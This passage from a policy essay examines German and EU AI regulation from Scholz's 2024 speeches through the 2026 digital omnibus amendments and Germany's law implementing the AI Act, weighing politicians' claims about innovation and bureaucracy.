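Scholz's fullest statement was his speech at the Frankfurt digital summit on 21 October 2024. He called the AI Act a "milestone" and the first comprehensive law of its kind in the world, meant to "offer protection without cutting off innovation". As evidence, he said Microsoft had invested in Germany because of this clear framework, not in spite of it.

The example is weak because Microsoft announced the investment three months before EU governments adopted the Act, and the money was for data centres and training, which the Act barely regulates. The company may still have liked knowing which rules were coming. But a firm of that size can afford the lawyers, so its comfort with the law is little evidence of how the law affects start-ups.

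Scholz also told his audience about the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members had adopted in New York the month before. He said Germany and Europe had pushed there for AI rules that were friendly to innovation and "above all" well targeted, and had insisted that the interests of companies and users count alongside those of states.

He spent more time on money and explained how European savings might reach young companies, which his Paris remarks do not. He wanted bigger tax breaks for private investment, and with France he was pressing in Brussels for a capital markets union, which would remove some of the national barriers between investors and companies. European capital would then no longer have to take a "detour" through the United States before being invested in Europe. He complained that Americans invested three times as much venture capital as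 Germans did, relative to the size of the economy, and said that this could not go on.

### Silence on the risks of advanced AI

In Frankfurt, Scholz spoke of "protection" without saying from what, and he did not mention misuse of advanced AI or loss of control over it.

Scholz's earlier statements survive mostly in press reports, so what they leave out is weaker evidence of his views. In August 2023 he invited AI executives to a cabinet retreat, among them the founder of Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models. Stickings's *AI bosses called in to speed up German bureaucracy* quotes him on the technology's "great potential" and on the many researchers and start-ups in the field who "come from our country", much the same claim he made in Paris. In June 2024 he told an economic forum in eastern Germany about exponentially increasing capacities and concluded that the economy would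 change faster, according to heise online's *Olaf Scholz* (2024). Expecting such growth is also a reason to ask about dangers, but heise's report presents the speech as being about the economy.

Scholz's government signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety, and in May 2024 Germany was one of ten countries that adopted the Seoul Declaration with the EU, which put safety alongside innovation and inclusion. But Germany had no national AI safety institute like the British or American ones, and it was not a member in its own right of the international network of such institutes that first met in November 2024. Scholz may well have discussed the risks of AI in a speech that these reports do not cover.

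### The attempt to keep the model rules voluntary

During the negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, the European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers of what the final law calls general-purpose AI models, but industry resisted. Before a meeting that October at which Scholz and Macron were to discuss the Act, the president of the industry association Bitkom (2023) urged them not to let it stifle AI with "rigid rules". Four days later, the Bundestag debated a conservative motion that wanted Germany to help shape the law in an "innovation-friendly" way (Deutscher Bundestag, *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung*, 2023).

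In November Germany, France and Italy argued in a joint paper that the Act should regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, because the risks lie in the uses. For the models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation", under which developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards, documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. Developers would face no penalties at first, though the EU could add some later if they kept breaking the code.

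There was a reasonable case for this. A general-purpose model has no single use, so its developer cannot foresee every risk, and fixed compliance costs would weigh more on Aleph Alpha or Mistral than on Google. The case against it seems stronger. A law about uses alone would leave most of the responsibility with a small company that builds hiring software on someone else's model, even though the company cannot inspect how that model was trained. And some of the dangers in the Bletchley declaration, such as help with biological weapons, come from what a model can do. Germany had signed that declaration less than three weeks before the paper became public.

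The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The deal of December 2023 legally requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, and developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The deal kept a code of practice as one way for companies to show that they comply. Germany held back its approval until the end of January 2024, then voted for the law with the other member states.

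Scholz's part in this is hard to determine. The ministries for economics, justice and digital affairs handled the negotiations, and it is not known what he and Macron agreed in October. But Germany is very unlikely to have joined such a proposal against the chancellor's wishes. In Frankfurt he praised a law whose rules on AI models his government had tried to weaken. He could still defend both positions by saying he wanted protection without losing innovation.

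### Merz, Habeck and Lindner on 11 February

The dispute over AI came up in the Bundestag on the second day of the summit, after Scholz had given his campaign speech without mentioning it. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht 212. Sitzung* (2025), Merz said that Germany had fallen to 22nd place in the EU on digitalisation and that the government was driving young people out of the country. He complained that founders went to England or Switzerland and that hardly any new companies stayed for good. Saskia Esken, co-leader of Scholz's party, called out to ask whether Merz had been in Paris too.

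Merz gave no figures for departing founders. Black Forest Labs stayed in Freiburg but took American money, which suggests that ownership can move abroad while the founders stay in Germany. That fits Scholz's worry about capital at least as well as it fits Merz's complaint.

Robert Habeck, the Green economics minister and candidate for chancellor, criticised Merz's emergency programme for the economy, which had money for restaurants and farm diesel but "not a word" on AI, quantum computing or a European cloud for government data. He wanted an "alliance for artificial intelligence" built on European and German values, so that Germany would not depend on American and Chinese corporations. He did not say who would join it or what it would cost. Later in the speech he argued that liberal democracy needs rules to limit power, and warned of a "technological autocratism" forming around Donald Trump.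 He was defending rules in general, but this came closer to a principle for governing AI than anything Scholz said that day.

Christian Lindner of the Free Democrats said, "If everything here grew like the bureaucracy, we would have no worries." He said the Americans were raising $500 billion of private capital for Stargate, while in the same week Habeck had announced 129 new posts for regulating AI at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator.

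### Testing the 129 posts

The number is correct. A draft law by the economics and justice ministries, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, provided for 99.7 specialist posts and 29.3 support posts, which the agency would fill in steps until 2027. The timing is less exact. Universität des Saarlandes notes a press report of 13 January 2025 on the staffing plan, eight days before the Stargate announcement.

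The comparison does not work. The posts and the agency's running costs would have come to about €18 million a year, far too little to compete with private investment for money. The posts would have added about 4 per cent to an agency that already had some 3,000 full-time staff, according to figures the government gave to the Bundestag. Part of the work was to help companies, with advice for start-ups and a "sandbox", a supervised scheme for testing AI systems, to which small firms would have had priority access. The European Commission, not the Bundesnetzagentur, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so a German rival to OpenAI would have had little to do with most of these officials.

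EU law also required Germany to name supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, whoever governed. Lindner was mocking the cost of enforcing the Act, but his own colleagues had approved it, and his party had run the justice and digital ministries when Germany voted for it.

Lindner still had a point, because agency staffing plans leave out the main burden of a regulation, which falls on the companies that must document their systems, hire lawyers and wait for answers. A founder who is unsure whether a product counts as high-risk may launch it in America first. In the same speech, Lindner argued that politicians cannot predict which technologies will succeed, citing the €10 billion in subsidies that had failed to bring an Intel chip factory to Magdeburg. If he was right, officials may be no better at predicting which technologies will do harm.

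Habeck's side could reply that the AI Act applies whether or not Germany has enough supervisors. With too few, companies have nobody to ask about the rules. Britain has no comparable law, yet it and France each produced one notable model in 2025, which gives a rough check on how much the Act explains Europe's gap. That is thin evidence, but most of the Act did not yet apply, so the shortage of large investors and of customers for computing power explains more of the gap than the Act can.

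### The push for simpler rules

France asked for looser rules more openly than Scholz did. It wanted to interpret the AI Act flexibly, according to Table.Media's *AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Agence Europe reported that France also called on the EU at the summit to "simplify procedures". The Commission moved the same way on the summit's second day, when it adopted a work programme that dropped its proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Scholz told the Bundestag that morning that Germany had got the EU to act on red tape, and he welcomed von der Leyen's plans to cut it. He did not ask for changes to the AI Act.

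In August 2025 Scholz's successor, Friedrich Merz, joined Macron in promising the Commission a joint proposal to simplify EU rules on AI, cybersecurity and data, including a common position on how the Act should apply (the Bundesregierung's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025)). On 19 November, the day after the two leaders' summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, the Commission proposed its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

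Talks on the AI part broke down in April 2026 over machines and other products that already have their own safety laws. Parliament and member states reached a deal in early May (Köver, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*). The changes became Regulation 2026/1744, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

| Part of the AI Act | Earlier date | Date after the omnibus |
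|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | December 2026 |

The ban covers systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Lawmakers took it up after users of the chatbot Grok made millions of such images within days. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists this as the ninth prohibited practice.

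Opinions on the rest differ. According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected that the special treatment of machinery would take dangerous equipment out of AI supervision, and that the Commission could apparently exempt further systems later without a new law. Vera Lúcia Raposo thought the changes too small. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only gained time. She is right that a delay does not lighten the duties, but sixteen months is a real concession to a company that was supposed to comply in August 2026.

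In 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed binding rules for uses of AI and voluntary ones for models. By late 2026 the EU had nearly the reverse. Its binding rules for models were in force and enforceable, but it had postponed most of those for high-risk uses. This is better for AI safety in the Bletchley sense, because the rules for models are the ones that deal with large-scale risks.

The EU may loosen its rules further. In October 2026, member states agreed on their position on a separate data omnibus, which would make it easier to train AI on personal data (Rudl 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*). They still have to negotiate it with Parliament.

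### German enforcement in late 2026

Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, as the Berlin research institute Weizenbaum-Institut noted that year. Merz's digital ministry at first kept the number of posts that Lindner had ridiculed, planning 129 in its summer 2025 draft (Bayern Innovativ's *Federal Network Agency to become AI watchdog* (2025)).

The government then cut the number by two thirds. The March 2026 bill, the Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), gave the Bundesnetzagentur 43 posts and added smaller numbers at other federal bodies. The Scholz government's draft had been titled a market surveillance law, and the new one was titled a "market surveillance and innovation promotion" law. The total burden on the state may not have shrunk, because the bill put public administration costs at about €49 million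 a year, two thirds of it for the states and municipalities, whose costs the earlier draft had not yet counted.

Lindner could see the cut as proof that 129 posts were too many. Bitkom also asked for lean structures, but it wanted the authorities to be able to advise companies, coordinate and supervise the market effectively.

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026. In an accompanying resolution, it welcomed an "innovation-friendly" framework with little bureaucracy and asked the Bundesnetzagentur to measure how useful the agency's advice was (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, approved the law in July after an attempt to send it to mediation failed (Pappelbaum, *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland*, 2026). It appeared in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the official law gazette, on 28 July,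 almost a year after the EU's deadline.

The Bundesnetzagentur is now the central authority, alongside the financial regulator and state bodies. It can enforce the AI Act's bans and its transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated images, but the high-risk rules, which will make up much of its work, do not start until December 2027. The bill provided for a later review of whether 43 posts are enough.
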